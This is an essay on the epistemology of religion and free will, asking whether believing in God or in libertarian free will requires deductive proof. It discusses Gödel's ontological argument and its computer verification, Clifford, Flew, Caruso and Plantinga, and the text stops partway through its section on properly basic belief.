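# Whether rational belief in God or libertarian free will requires deductive proof

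## Proof, belief and the two disputed claims

Some critics of religion hold that nobody can rationally believe in God without a proof that God exists. People who believe in libertarian free will, which no prior cause determines, sometimes face the same demand. Thinkers before the Enlightenment offered arguments for God's existence, but, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Religious Epistemology*, they seldom assumed that a believer needed one. That assumption took hold in the Enlightenment. Its opponents reply that people can prove very little outside mathematics and that weaker grounds are enough, or that some beliefs need no argument at all.

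Both beliefs are minority views among professional philosophers. Metcalf (2025), in *Theism and Atheism*, reports that about 67% of philosophers in the English-speaking world accept or lean toward atheism. In a 2009 survey, 13.7% of respondents accepted or leaned toward the libertarian view of free will, compared with 59.1% for its main rival, compatibilism. Peter van Inwagen, who reports the 2009 figures in *Thinking about Free Will*, warns that the respondents did not all mean the same thing by these terms.

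### Arguments and proofs

In philosophy, an argument is a set of statements made up of a conclusion and one or more premises offered in support of it. An argument is valid if its conclusion must be true whenever all its premises are true. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Validity and Soundness* gives an example: Elizabeth owns either a Honda or a Saturn; she does not own a Honda; therefore she owns a Saturn. The argument that all toasters are made of gold, all gold things are time machines, and therefore all toasters are time machines is also valid, even though its premises are false. A sound argument is valid and has only true premises, so its conclusion must be true.

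A bad argument can have a true conclusion. If someone infers that Elizabeth owns a Saturn because her sister does, the inference is poor, but Elizabeth may still own one. Likewise, a critic who refutes an argument for God's existence has removed one reason for believing in God but has not yet given any reason to think there is no God.

Soundness is also of limited use in a dispute, because a sound argument can fail to persuade anyone. Suppose that Elizabeth owns a Saturn and no Honda, but nobody in the room knows what she drives. The argument about her car is then sound but convinces nobody. The same can happen with arguments about God. If God exists, this argument is sound: "Either God exists or seven is an even number; seven is not an even number; therefore God exists." If God does not exist, the corresponding argument for atheism ("Either there is no God or seven is an even number...")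 is sound instead. One of the two is therefore sound, but neither would persuade anyone, because nobody has a reason to accept the first premise unless they already accept the conclusion. William Lane Craig (1997) writes in *In Defense of the Kalam Cosmological Argument* that if his favourite argument for a creator failed to persuade atheists, it might still be sound and support belief in God; it would "just not be very useful in evangelism."

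Mathematicians, by contrast, do convince one another, and the philosopher Graham Oppy examines how in *Prospects for Successful Proofs of Theism or Atheism*. He describes a proof as a sequence of steps that ends in the desired conclusion. Each step must be an assumption of the proof, a result mathematicians have already proved, a consequence of earlier lines, or a temporary supposition made to see what follows from it. A philosopher can set out an argument about God in the same form, but philosophers lack the agreement that mathematicians have. Competent judges rarely have serious disputes about which axioms a mathematical proof may start from or which claims may appear along the way, and Oppy thinks there could be no practice of proving things without stable agreement of this kind.

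Mathematicians do not all accept the same methods of proof. Intuitionists, for example, reject some classical methods, such as showing that a thing exists merely by deriving a contradiction from the supposition that it does not. But both camps can agree on whether a theorem has a classical proof, even while they disagree about whether anyone ought to accept classical proofs. Axioms also do not have to be more obvious than the theorems that rest on them. Many set theorists defend the axiom of choice (roughly, that given any collection of non-empty sets, one can pick a member from each, even with no rule for picking) partly by pointing to the results they could not prove without it.

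By this measure, a proof that God exists would be a derivation whose premises and steps competent people do not seriously dispute. Oppy argues that we have strong evidence that no existing argument for or against God's existence qualifies, because well-informed Christians and well-informed atheists have examined them all carefully and still disagree. That seems right, but it follows quickly from a definition of proof that requires agreement. It shows only that philosophers have not settled the question among themselves, and one of the disputed arguments could still be sound.

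### Belief, knowledge and rationality

To believe something is to take it to be true. Confidence comes in degrees, and philosophers represent a person's confidence in a claim as a number from 0 to 1, called her credence. Suppose a neighbour has seen a Saturn parked in Elizabeth's drive every morning for a year. He believes that she owns it, and his credence might be 0.95. Certainty would be a credence of 1. People also call a claim "certain" when a person could not be mistaken about it. For example, a man can be wrong that the grass is green, but he can hardly be wrong that it looks green to him.

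Knowledge depends on the world as well as on the believer. If Elizabeth only rents the car, the neighbour does not know that she owns it, however confident he is, because nobody can know what is false. A lucky guess is not knowledge either. Philosophers generally add that the belief must have the right sort of grounds or source, but they have never agreed on what the right sort is. Most of them think we know many things we are not certain of.

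A person can have more doubt about the conclusion of a valid argument than about any one of its premises, because doubts about the premises can add up. Suppose someone has a credence of 0.9 in each of two premises. To be consistent, she must have a credence of at least 0.8 in the conclusion (1 minus her doubt of 0.1 about each premise). If her credence in each premise is only 0.7, the minimum falls to 0.4. She can therefore consistently think that each premise is more likely true than false and that the conclusion is more likely false than true.

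The neighbour who did not know about the rental holds a belief that is rational but false. A belief can also be true but irrational. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes someone who believes, correctly, that the centre of the earth is molten metal, but only because he thinks he travels there every night, while it is cool. Rationality depends more on how a person believes than on what she believes, so it varies with her situation. Suppose that Thomas Aquinas, who knew nothing of inertia, thought that God must be at work to keep the planets moving. Given the best physics of the thirteenth century, that may have been sensible, but a physicist who offered the same reason today would not have that excuse. The encyclopedia's article therefore frames the question as whether belief in God is rational for a particular person at a particular time and place.

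An atheist can think that a theist's belief is false but entirely reasonable, and a theist can think the same of an atheist's belief. The demand for proof concerns whether a belief is reasonable, so someone who demands proof that God exists is not yet claiming that God does not exist.

### God and free will

Theism is the view that there is an all-powerful, all-knowing and perfectly good creator. Oppy counts belief in any god as theism and calls belief in this one "generic monotheism", but the narrower sense is the common one in disputes about proof. Atheists believe that there is no such being, and agnostics suspend judgment. Naturalists go further than atheists and believe that there are no supernatural beings or forces, so someone who believes in ghosts could be an atheist but not a naturalist. Oppy recommends treating the debate as one between theists and naturalists, because atheism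 is only a denial, while naturalists have a positive picture of the world to set against the theist's.

In van Inwagen's sense, people have free will if they are sometimes able to act otherwise than they do. Many other philosophers now use the phrase for whatever freedom moral responsibility requires, which may or may not be the same thing. Determinism, the supposed threat to free will, is the thesis that the past and the laws of nature together fix everything that happens. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arguments for Incompatibilism* (2003) defines it more exactly as the thesis that a complete description of the world at any one time, together with a complete statement of the laws, would logically entail a complete description of the world at every other time. Every event could have a cause even if determinism is false, because a cause might only make its effect likely. According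 to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Determinism*, there is no agreement on whether determinism is true.

Compatibilists think that free will and determinism can both be true. Incompatibilists think that if determinism is true, no one has free will. A libertarian is an incompatibilist who takes one further step, and the view is best seen as two claims joined together:

- If determinism is true, no one has free will.
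- We do have free will.

Libertarians hold that free will is incompatible with determinism and that we have free will. Together, these claims entail that determinism is false. A proof of incompatibilism alone would not establish libertarianism, because hard determinists also accept incompatibilism. They conclude that we have no free will because they think determinism is true, or near enough. Philosophers who think free will is impossible for creatures like us, whether or not determinism is true, could accept the proof too. Libertarians therefore also need a reason to believe that we are free. They usually start from ordinary life. When we deliberate or regret something, we assume that more than one course of action was open to us. Compatibilists can share that assumption, so an argument for free will alone does not establish libertarianism either.

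Libertarians can accept that free choices have causes. Some hold that the person herself causes her choice, and that no earlier event makes her choose as she does. Others hold that her reasons cause the choice without determining it, so she could have chosen differently with the same reasons and the same past. Only a few say that free choices have no cause.

### Two arguments

The kalam cosmological argument takes its name from kalam, a tradition of Islamic theology in which it has a long history. Craig is its best-known modern defender. It is very short:

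1. If something begins to exist, it has a cause.
2. The universe began to exist.
3. So the universe has a cause.

God does not appear in any of these lines. Craig thinks we can derive several of God's traditional attributes by analysing what a cause of the universe would have to be like. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Cosmological Argument* sets out a longer version, in which he adds that science cannot explain the beginning of the universe, because scientific explanations appeal to laws and initial conditions, which are themselves part of the universe. He concludes that the cause must be personal. A theist who relies on the argument needs these extra steps, and further ones to show that the creator is perfectly good.

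Van Inwagen's Consequence Argument is an argument for incompatibilism. He has given it several formal versions, but the informal one, from his 1983 book *An Essay on Free Will*, comes to this:

1. If determinism is true, everything we do is a consequence of the laws of nature and events in the remote past.
2. It is not up to us what happened before we were born.
3. It is not up to us what the laws of nature are.
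4. So, if determinism is true, the consequences of these things, our own actions among them, are not up to us.

The last step relies on the principle, stated in *A master argument for incompatibilism?*, that whatever is a consequence of things beyond our control is also beyond our control.

Van Inwagen traces the argument to a conversation in 1965, when a fellow graduate student told him that most philosophers thought free will and determinism were compatible. He reasoned roughly as follows. Suppose Alice lives in a deterministic world and is going to stay in prison, but is able to escape. Then she is able to bring about a future that the actual past and laws of nature do not allow. In that future, either there has been a break between the present and the past, or the past was different all the way back to the Big Bang, or the laws of nature are not the ones we have. Van Inwagen thinks it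 is obvious that Alice cannot bring about such a future. He had great trouble publishing the argument because the referees thought its conclusion was known to be false.

### Five possible standards

How strong must the case for God or libertarian free will be before a person can rationally believe in either? Here are five possible answers, from the strictest to the most lenient.

1. **Undisputed proof.** The believer needs a valid derivation from premises that competent people do not seriously dispute. This is the mathematician's standard.
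2. **A knockdown argument.** The believer needs an argument so strong that anyone who understood it would be strongly irrational to reject its conclusion. Some people might reject it anyway, so long as they were irrational to do so. Oppy once asked something close to this of the kalam argument, and, as Craig tells it, changed his test after a referee complained that it was too severe.
3. **An argument that would convince a neutral listener.** The listener is imaginary: a rational and patient person, sometimes called the ideal agnostic, who has no leaning either way. The argument does not have to win over committed opponents.
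4. **A conclusion more probable than not.** The believer's evidence, taken as a whole, must make the claim likelier than its denial. No single argument has to carry the weight, and the reasoning need not be deductive.
5. **Belief without argument.** The believer needs no argument, provided that she has no good reason to give the belief up. Hardly anyone argues her way to the belief that she had breakfast this morning; she remembers it. Some theists think that belief in God can be reasonable in much the same way, and a libertarian might say so of the belief that she could have chosen differently.

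## The case for demanding proof

Anyone who understands a proof can check it. A mathematician who doubts a theorem can go through the derivation line by line, whether or not she likes the result or trusts the person who found it. But a man who believes in God because he once felt God's presence cannot let a doubter examine that experience.

A demand for proof also guards against wishful thinking. Many people would like there to be a good God, and few enjoy the thought that they could never have chosen differently, so they may accept weak evidence too easily. They may also believe what their neighbours believe. In *The Presumption of Atheism* (1972), the English philosopher Antony Flew notes how much religious opinions vary from one society to another, and thinks we should be especially wary of them for that reason.

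A proof can also end a dispute. No school of mathematicians denies that there are infinitely many prime numbers. Leibniz wanted the same for philosophy. *Notes on Gödel's and Scott's variants of the ontological argument* (Benzmüller and Scott, 2025) quotes his hope that a suitable symbolic language would let us reason about metaphysics and morals much as we do about geometry. Two philosophers who disagreed could then say "Calculemus" ("let us calculate") and work out who was right.

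These are good reasons to want a proof, but it takes a further argument to show that a belief is irrational without one. That argument depends largely on what the critic means by "proof". She may mean a demonstration, in which the conclusion follows from premises that are themselves certain. She may instead mean proof beyond reasonable doubt, as in a criminal trial, or only sufficient evidence. A believer could meet one of these standards and fail another.

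### Demonstration

Aristotle described the ideal of demonstration in the *Posterior Analytics*. A demonstration is a valid argument from premises that are true, need no proof of their own, and are known better than the conclusion. In the best case, the premises also explain the conclusion. In one of Aristotle's examples, we know that the planets are near and that near things do not twinkle, so we can infer that the planets do not twinkle, and we also know why. Someone who starts from the fact that the planets do not twinkle can infer that they are near, but does not learn why they are near.

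Thomas Aquinas thought that we have to argue for God's existence in this reverse direction, from effects we can see to their cause, because we do not know God's nature well enough to start from it. The first of his "Five Ways" of arguing for God's existence starts from change. Some things change, and anything that changes is changed by something else. A chain of changers cannot go on for ever, because without a first member none of the others would change anything. So there is a first changer that nothing else changes, and Aquinas identifies it with God. The chain need not stretch back in time. In his example, a stick moves something only while a hand moves the stick. He did not rely on the kalam argument's premise that the universe began to exist, because he thought we know that only by faith.

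Some commentators deny that Aquinas meant the Five Ways as proofs. Flew replies that Aquinas plainly said they were, since he wrote that the existence of God "can be demonstrated". In 1870 the First Vatican Council made a similar claim Catholic dogma, declaring that we can know God for certain from the created world, "by the natural light of human reason". An earlier draft used the Latin word for "demonstrated", but the Council replaced it with "known for certain", which might allow for a route to certainty other than demonstration.

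Aquinas and the Council were confident that someone could prove God's existence, but neither made proof a condition of reasonable belief. Aquinas says that a person who cannot follow a demonstration may accept its conclusion on faith.

Edward Feser, a Catholic philosopher, defends the same tradition today. In *Five Proofs of the Existence of God* (2017), he presents arguments that he traces to Aristotle, Plotinus, Augustine, Aquinas and Leibniz, and he holds that they prove their conclusion. According to the Aristotelian argument, change happens when something potential becomes actual, as when hot coffee becomes cold, and only something already actual can cause this. Feser argues that things also depend on such causes for their existence at each moment, and that the series of causes must end in something with no unrealised potential. Critics ask why a thing should need anything to keep it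 in existence, since it may simply continue to exist until something destroys it.

Feser could be right despite this disagreement, because Aristotle did not require everyone to accept a demonstration's premises. But a disputed demonstration lacks one of the main attractions of proof. A theist and an atheist could each believe they had a demonstration, and they would need some other way to find out who was mistaken.

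### Gödel's ontological argument

The logician Kurt Gödel's argument for God's existence looks more like mathematics than most such arguments do. It is an ontological argument, so it starts from the concept of God rather than from anything we observe. In 1970 Gödel showed Dana Scott some notes on it and asked him to keep them confidential. Scott is still embarrassed that he mentioned a slightly altered version in a seminar soon afterwards.

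Gödel takes the idea of a "positive" property as basic and does not define it. A God-like being is one that has every positive property. Scott's version, as Benzmüller and Woltzenlogel Paleo (2013), in *Formalization, Mechanization and Automation of Gödel's Proof of God's Existence*, set it out, has five axioms:

1. Of any property and its negation, exactly one is positive.
2. If a positive property necessarily implies another property, that one is positive too.
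3. Being God-like is positive.
4. Positive properties are necessarily positive.
5. Necessary existence is positive.

The first stage of the argument shows that a God-like being is possible. Suppose that nothing could have a certain positive property. Then that property would necessarily imply every other property, since nothing could ever have the first and lack the second. It would even imply its own negation. By axiom 2 the negation would be positive too, which contradicts axiom 1. So for every positive property, something could have it, and by axiom 3 being God-like is one of these properties. (Alvin Plantinga's ontological argument, by contrast, takes God's possibility as a premise.)

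The next stage moves from possibility to necessity. An essence of a thing is a property it has that necessarily implies all its other properties. A thing has necessary existence if, for each of its essences, there must be something with that essence. Axioms 1 and 4 make being God-like an essence of any God-like being, and by axiom 5 such a being has necessary existence. So if there is a God-like being, there must be one. We already know that there could be one, so it could be that there must be one. In the logic that philosophers usually apply to this kind of necessity, anything that could be necessary is true. So there is a God-like being, and therefore there must be one.

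In 2013 Benzmüller and Woltzenlogel Paleo used computers to check this argument. Some of their programs searched for a derivation and others checked one step by step, confirming that the conclusion follows from the axioms. Another program, which looks for ways to make a set of axioms true, found that Scott's axioms are consistent, meaning that they could all be true together. According to Benzmüller and Scott, its example is a single possible world containing one thing, which is God-like. The axioms' consistency gives us no reason to think that they are true of our world.

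Gödel's own axioms turned out to be inconsistent because his definition of a thing's essence left out the requirement that the thing have the property. A property that nothing could have, such as being different from itself, necessarily implies every property, so by Gödel's definition it is an essence of everything. If a thing had necessary existence, something would therefore have to be different from itself, so nothing could have necessary existence. But necessary existence is a positive property, and we have just seen that every positive property is one that something could have.

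Benzmüller and Woltzenlogel Paleo report in *The Inconsistency in Gödel's Ontological Argument* that nobody noticed the contradiction until the program Leo-II found it in 2013. Robert Adams had remarked in 1995 that the definition led to undesirable conclusions, but he did not say that the axioms were inconsistent. Scott had added the missing clause to his version because it seemed natural, without knowing that it avoided a contradiction. In an online exchange with Benzmüller (2022), the mathematician Timothy Chow called the problem a "minor, fixable bug", and one clause does fix it. Still, people had written about the argument for some forty years without noticing the contradiction, which is a strong case for checking such arguments by machine.

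Jordan Howard Sobel pointed out in 1987 that Scott's repaired version leads to "modal collapse," in which every truth is a necessary truth. If Elizabeth owns a Saturn, then a God-like being has the property of being such that Elizabeth owns a Saturn. Being God-like necessarily implies all of that being's properties, and the axioms imply that there must be a God-like being. So Elizabeth must own a Saturn, and she could not have bought a Honda instead. The computer checks confirm this derivation too. Anyone who accepts the axioms therefore has to give up free will in van Inwagen's sense, because nobody could ever have acted otherwise. A theist who is also a libertarian has to reject at least one axiom.

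Benzmüller and Scott think Gödel may have welcomed this result. *A Simplified Variant of Gödel's Ontological Argument* (2022) offers a theory meant to avoid it and lists earlier ones by C. Anthony Anderson and Melvin Fitting. In 2026 Piergiorgio Odifreddi and Thiago Gomes argued that the collapse is unavoidable if the positive properties form an "ultrafilter" with God as its source. (Roughly, for every property, an ultrafilter contains either that property or its negation, but not both. It also contains whatever its members imply and, for any two members, the property of having both.) Benzmüller disproves this in *Demodalising Gödel's God?* (2026) with a model of two possible worlds and a single God-like being who exists in both. Each world has the required ultrafilter, but one sentence is true in only one of the worlds, so not every truth is necessary.

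Axiom 4 is false in this model. Benzmüller proves that if the positive properties form an ultrafilter, then axiom 4 holds if and only if the collapse does. For example, the property of being such that Elizabeth owns a Saturn is positive in exactly those worlds where she owns one. So if positive properties have to stay positive from one possible world to the next, truths have to stay true. Philosophers disagreed about where the collapse came from, and within this framework a calculation answered the question, which is close to what Leibniz hoped for.

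But no such calculation can show that the axioms are true, and there are reasons to doubt them. Having red hair and not having red hair both seem neutral, yet by axiom 1 one of them is positive. Axiom 3 is not obvious either. Gödel derived it from the principle that any number of positive properties, even infinitely many, combine into a positive property. Benzmüller shows that if we may only combine them two at a time, there is a model with infinitely many things in which Gödel's axioms are true and nothing is God-like. Benzmüller and Scott also restated the axioms for negative properties and derived the necessary existence of an "Evil-like" being. It has exactly the same properties as the God-like one, so the formal argument does not establish that either is good.

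Benzmüller and Woltzenlogel Paleo said in their first report that critical discussion of the axioms "remains a human responsibility", and it still does. In *Gödel's and Scott's Variants of the Ontological Argument in Lean 4*, Benzmüller (2026) used a different proof checker to prove the main results again, including the inconsistency, Scott's theorem and the modal collapse. He says that this is not a new philosophical analysis. An atheist can accept all these results and reject an axiom. Scott's version is valid, but it is not a deductive proof that God exists, because competent people seriously dispute its premises.

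### Sufficient evidence

The English mathematician W. K. Clifford asked for less than deductive proof. In his essay *The Ethics of Belief* (1877), he imagines a shipowner about to send a ship full of emigrants to sea. The ship is old and often needs repairs, and people have told him it may not be seaworthy. An overhaul would be expensive. He reminds himself that the ship has come home safely from many voyages, trusts in Providence, and talks himself into sincerely believing it is sound. The ship sinks in mid-ocean, and he collects the insurance money.

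Clifford holds the shipowner responsible for the deaths, however sincere the man was, because he had no right to his belief on the evidence he had. In Clifford's view, the owner would have been just as guilty if the ship had arrived safely. Clifford concludes that it is "wrong always, everywhere, and for anyone, to believe anything upon insufficient evidence". He applies this to trivial beliefs too, because he thinks each time we believe something for a bad reason, we get worse at testing our beliefs and encourage other people to be credulous.

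Clifford requires sufficient evidence for belief, not deductive proof. The shipowner in Clifford's example could have had the ship inspected and repaired, which would have given him good evidence that it was sound, though no inspection can prove that a ship will cross the ocean. A theist could in principle meet Clifford's standard with testimony, or with arguments that only make God's existence probable. Clifford does not say exactly how much evidence is sufficient. William James replied that some decisions cannot wait for the evidence, and van Inwagen has asked why people who quote Clifford against religion so seldom apply his principle to their politics or philosophy.

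The shipowner is a persuasive case partly because so much is wrong with his conduct. He stood to gain from the belief, he could easily have checked it, and other people would drown if he was mistaken. A woman who believes on thin evidence that there is life on a distant planet may be too sure of herself, but she doesn't seem to have done anything comparable. So one could agree with Clifford about the ship and conclude only that we need good evidence before we risk other people's lives.

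### The presumption of atheism

Flew thinks that a debate about God should start from atheism and leave the burden of proof with the theist, just as a criminal court presumes innocence and leaves the prosecution to prove guilt. He uses "atheist" in an unusual sense, for anyone who does not believe in God. He calls this "negative atheism", and reserves "positive atheism" for the belief that there is no God. The theist must first explain what she means by "God" well enough to show that such a being could exist, and then give sufficient reason to think that one does.

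Flew says that he uses the word "proof" in its ordinary sense, which covers "any and every variety of sufficient reason", rather than in the strictly deductive sense. A prosecutor can prove that a man is guilty without deducing it from premises that nobody could deny. Flew thinks that people who confuse the two senses hear that nobody can demonstrate God's existence and wrongly conclude that nobody needs to give any reason for believing in it. He adds in the 1976 version of his essay, *The presumption of atheism*, that a theist who claims only that God probably exists has the same burden.

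Theists sometimes complain that the presumption of atheism assumes they are wrong. Flew answers that a presumption is only a starting point. A court that assumed everyone was innocent could never convict anybody. When the prosecution proved George Joseph Smith guilty of murder, it overcame the presumption of innocence, but it did not show that the court should have started from anywhere else. In the same way, a theist could accept the presumption of atheism and then defeat it.

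Flew argues that the debate about God should start from a presumption of atheism. An old legal maxim puts the burden of proof on the person who affirms something, but Flew admits that it does not help much, because one can reword almost any denial as an affirmation. A debating society could, for example, consider the motion "That this house takes its stand for positive atheism". He argues instead that a presumption is a policy, and that the right policy depends on what we are trying to do. People who cared more about punishing all the guilty than about sparing the innocent could rationally presume guilt. Flew thinks that in the debate about God we are trying to find out whether we can know that God exists. Knowledge requires grounds, so we should not believe until somebody produces some.

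Theists often reply that anyone who asserts that there is no God owes reasons too. They are right, and Flew's argument does not exempt positive atheists. If neither side has produced any grounds, he thinks only negative atheism and agnosticism are reasonable. Anyone who goes further and believes that there is no God, or nothing supernatural at all, is making a claim about the world and has to support it. Aquinas stated two arguments for such a claim, as objections for him to answer. The first is that there is evil in the world, which an unlimitedly good being would have eliminated. The second is that natural causes and human decisions can explain everything we observe, so we have no need of God. Flew takes the Five Ways as an attempt to meet the second objection, which would mean that Aquinas was willing to take on the burden of proof himself.

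A more serious limitation is that Flew is chiefly concerned with knowledge, and he accepts that a belief can be reasonable without being knowledge. In his example, a general reasonably trusts his intelligence officers about enemy tanks that have in fact left. A theist might likewise reasonably believe that God exists without being able to establish it. But critics have given reasons to doubt that religious experience is a way of perceiving anything, and Flew thinks that a believer who relies on such experience without trying to answer them is no longer rational.

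The burden of proof is harder to place in the dispute about free will, because libertarians and hard determinists both make claims about the world. By Flew's reasoning, both need grounds, and we should start by believing neither.

### Proof beyond reasonable doubt

Flew took the presumption of innocence from the criminal courts but not their standard of proof. Other philosophers have taken the standard as well, and have applied it to free will. Their target is retributivism, the view that wrongdoers deserve to suffer simply because they have knowingly done wrong, whether or not their suffering does anybody any good. Richard Double charged libertarians with being hard-hearted, because most of them hold people responsible for choices of a special kind while lacking good evidence that people make such choices. Derk Pereboom and Benjamin Vilhauer argued that we should not punish people on the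 strength of their free will unless we can establish it beyond reasonable doubt. Caruso (2020), in *Justice without Retribution*, builds on their work. His argument is roughly this:

1. Legal punishment does people serious harm, so the justification for it must meet a very high standard.
2. Retributivists justify punishment by assuming that people are free and responsible in a way that makes them deserve to suffer.
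3. That assumption faces powerful objections that nobody has resolved, so it falls far short of the standard.
4. So retributive punishment is, on the face of it, seriously wrong.

A libertarian cannot meet this demand by saying that free will is possible, or that the arguments against it are inconclusive. Caruso compares the libertarian to a newspaper editor who receives a tip that would ruin a politician's career. She has to verify the story before she prints it, and it is not enough that nobody has shown it to be false. Caruso makes the same demand of compatibilists, because their account of why people deserve to suffer is also in dispute.

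A retributivist has to establish more than free will. According to the reply *Humility, Not Doubt*, Adam Kolber requires very high confidence in several claims, including that people generally have free will and that punishment by the state is an appropriate response to wrongdoing. Small doubts about these claims add up, as they do with the premises of an argument. A judge with a credence of 0.95 in each of five such claims can consistently have a credence as low as 0.75 that all five are true, and a juror who was only 75% sure that the defendant committed the crime should vote to acquit.

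This may be too strict. Another reply to Kolber, *What Unconditional Credence in Individual Desert Claims Does Retributivism Require?*, disputes that retributivists need such a high credence. The alternatives to retribution can also harm people. Caruso would detain dangerous offenders for much the same reason that we quarantine people with dangerous diseases, and detention would still deprive them of their freedom. In *Expanding The Scope of The Epistemic Argument*, Shaw says the argument's core claim is that it is wrong to inflict serious harm intentionally without a highly credible moral case for doing so, and she holds Caruso's proposal to a similar standard. Few policies that involve serious harm rest on moral claims that nobody can reasonably doubt, so a government that applied this standard consistently might be able to do very little about crime.

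Even if the argument succeeds, it applies only to what we may do to people. A juror can be right both to think that the defendant probably did it and to vote to acquit. Similarly, a judge could believe in libertarian free will with a credence of 0.7 and refuse to send anyone to prison on the basis of that belief. Caruso himself allows for this, since he distinguishes an ordinary burden of proof, for questions with no practical consequences, from a heavier one for questions where a wrong answer would be harmful.

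Vilhauer's treatment of praise supports the same conclusion. He thinks we may praise someone if doing so harms nobody and there is reasonable doubt that she lacked free will. So evidence that is enough to justify praise can be too weak to justify punishment. The standard for acting on a belief in free will can change while the belief stays the same. It would be odd if a man ought to believe in free will when he thanks his neighbour and stop believing in it when he sits on a jury.

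Clifford would have objected to separating belief from action like this. He thought that a person with a strong belief cannot investigate the question fairly, and that what we believe eventually affects what we do. His objection has some force, and it gives a judge good reason to keep her views on free will under review. But jurors can acquit people they think are probably guilty. The distinction between belief and action also applies to belief in God. A father who refuses medicine for his sick daughter because he is sure that God will heal her needs far better grounds than a father who prays at her bedside while the doctor treats her, even if both believe in God with equal confidence.

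## Belief that does not rest on proof or argument

A father who prays at his daughter's bedside probably didn't come to believe in God through argument, and few people come to believe that they choose freely that way. If every belief needs a proof, these people are irrational, even if there are good arguments they have never read. According to Church Life Journal's *The Primacy of Personal Knowledge of God’s Existence*, Christians who answer atheists with philosophical proofs often accept a similar demand for proof without noticing.

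### Why we cannot prove everything

Anyone who proves something relies on a premise he has not proved. Suppose Elizabeth's neighbour tries to prove that she owns a Saturn by producing a registration document with her name on it. A doubter asks him to prove that the document is genuine. He telephones the licensing office, and the doubter asks him to prove that the clerk told the truth. If the neighbour tries to prove every premise, he will either go on for ever or return to a premise he has already used and argue in a circle. Plantinga's *Reason and Belief in God* describes a man who argues in such a circle. He believes that the Bible is authoritative because God is its author, and that God is its author because the Bible, being authoritative, says so. To avoid both outcomes, the neighbour has to stop at a premise he has not proved.

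Mathematicians stop at their axioms, and a critic might allow everyone to do the same. But a proof needs more than premises. In 1895 Lewis Carroll, the author of *Alice in Wonderland* and a logician at Oxford, published a short dialogue between Achilles and a tortoise. Carroll, in *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles*, takes a small piece of reasoning from Euclid:

- (A) Things that are equal to the same thing are equal to each other.
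- (B) Two sides of this triangle are equal to the same thing.
- (Z) The two sides are equal to each other.

The tortoise accepts A and B, but says he does not yet accept that if A and B are true, Z must be true. He challenges Achilles to force him to accept Z. Achilles asks him to grant the missing claim as a further premise, C, and the tortoise does so at once. But he does not yet accept that if A, B and C are true, Z must be true. Achilles writes that down as D, and the tortoise grants it and asks for E. When the narrator comes back some months later, Achilles has reached step 1,001 and his notebook is nearly full.

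Abeles and Moktefi (2017) report in *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles* that nobody replied to Carroll's dialogue in his lifetime, though philosophers of logic now treat it as a classic. Its usual lesson is that a rule of inference cannot function as one more premise. At some point a reasoner has to stop collecting premises and draw the conclusion. She could try to prove that her rule never leads from truth to falsehood, but that proof would also need a rule, very likely the same one. This is no reason to doubt the reasoning about the triangle, because Achilles was entitled to infer Z from A and B before he had proved anything about inference.

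### The demand applied to itself

Nobody has proved that we should believe only what has been proved, so a critic who believes this principle violates it. She might answer that she is recommending a policy, as Flew did with his presumption of atheism, and that policies are neither true nor false. This avoids the contradiction, but she presumably still believes that we would be better off following her policy, and she has not proved that.

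The view that rational belief requires deductive proof is hard to believe, because it would require us to give up many ordinary beliefs. I might dream of a table that looks exactly like a real one, so no description of how things look to me entails that there is a table in front of me. Bertrand Russell pointed out that the world could have begun five minutes ago, complete with our memories of a longer past. It is also logically possible for a person to groan and limp without feeling any pain. In each case the belief could be false even if the evidence were the same, so there is no valid argument from the evidence alone to the belief. We could make the argument about the past valid by adding that memory is generally reliable, but nobody knows how to prove that without relying on memory.

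The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy extends the point to moral beliefs and philosophical positions in general. Very few philosophers could prove their views about truth or the nature of language from premises that nobody could doubt, yet their colleagues do not usually call them irrational for holding those views. The article raises the question of why belief in God should have to meet a higher standard. Higher stakes are one possible reason, but we have seen that they bear mainly on what a person may do to others because of a belief.

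The philosopher Michael Scriven proposed that if the arguments for God's existence all fail, we should believe that there is no God, just as we believe that there is no Santa Claus, rather than merely suspend judgment. We cannot disbelieve every claim for which we have no evidence, because sometimes we have no evidence for either a claim or its denial. Scriven seems to have meant his rule only for claims that something exists. Plantinga replies that one such claim is that there exists a human being whom God did not create. If we had no evidence for either this claim or God's existence, Scriven's rule would require us to believe both that God created every human being and that there is no God.

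Scriven could avoid this problem by restricting the rule further, to things we would expect to have found by now if they existed. Failing to find such a thing is a good reason to think it does not exist. We disbelieve in Santa Claus, for example, because parents would not have to buy the presents if he existed. An atheist could try to show that God is also such a thing, but she would then be arguing against God's existence and no longer relying on the theist's failure to argue for it.

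### Logic and changing one's mind

Logic alone does not require someone who has a proof to believe its conclusion. Gilbert Harman made this point in *Change in View* (1986), where he distinguished logic, which is about what follows from what, from reasoning, which is changing or keeping one's beliefs. Suppose the neighbour believes that Elizabeth is at home whenever her car is in the drive, and that her car is there now. It follows that she is at home. But if he then sees her get off a bus, it would be silly for him to conclude that she is at home. He should give up one of his premises, though he cannot work out which by logic alone. He also has no reason to fill his head with the endless other things that follow from his beliefs, such as that either Elizabeth owns a Saturn or the moon is made of cheese.

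Plantinga similarly imagines a theist who rejects agent causation, the view of some libertarians that a person herself causes her choice. If someone convinces her that this rejection is inconsistent with her belief in God, she could stop believing in God or start believing in agent causation. The inconsistency does not settle which. She might even reject a step of the argument, or decide that she was wrong to think the conclusion followed. G. E. Moore answered sceptics by keeping the belief they attacked and rejecting one of their premises.

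A proof gives someone a reason to accept its conclusion only if she is surer of the premises, taken together, than she is that the conclusion is false. Plantinga draws the odd consequence that a sound argument can leave someone knowing less than before. Suppose an atheist knows that certain premises are true, but holds one of them less firmly than his atheism. If a theist shows him that the premises entail God's existence, he might reject the one he holds less firmly, and so no longer know it.

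These points count against the demand that we prove whatever we believe, but they do not show that belief in God or libertarian free will is reasonable. An astrologer could cite the story of the tortoise and the fact that nobody can prove that other people have minds, and conclude that he needs no proof that the planets govern our love lives. He would be right, but he would still need to say what else supports his belief, just as theists and libertarians do.

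### Belief in God as a starting point

Alvin Plantinga, an American philosopher in the Reformed (Calvinist) tradition, claims that belief in God can be properly basic. He calls a belief basic if a person does not base it on her other beliefs, and properly basic if it is also reasonable for her to hold it that way. I believe that 24 times 24 is 576 because I have worked it out, but I believe that 2 plus 1 is 3 without working anything out, so only the second belief is basic.

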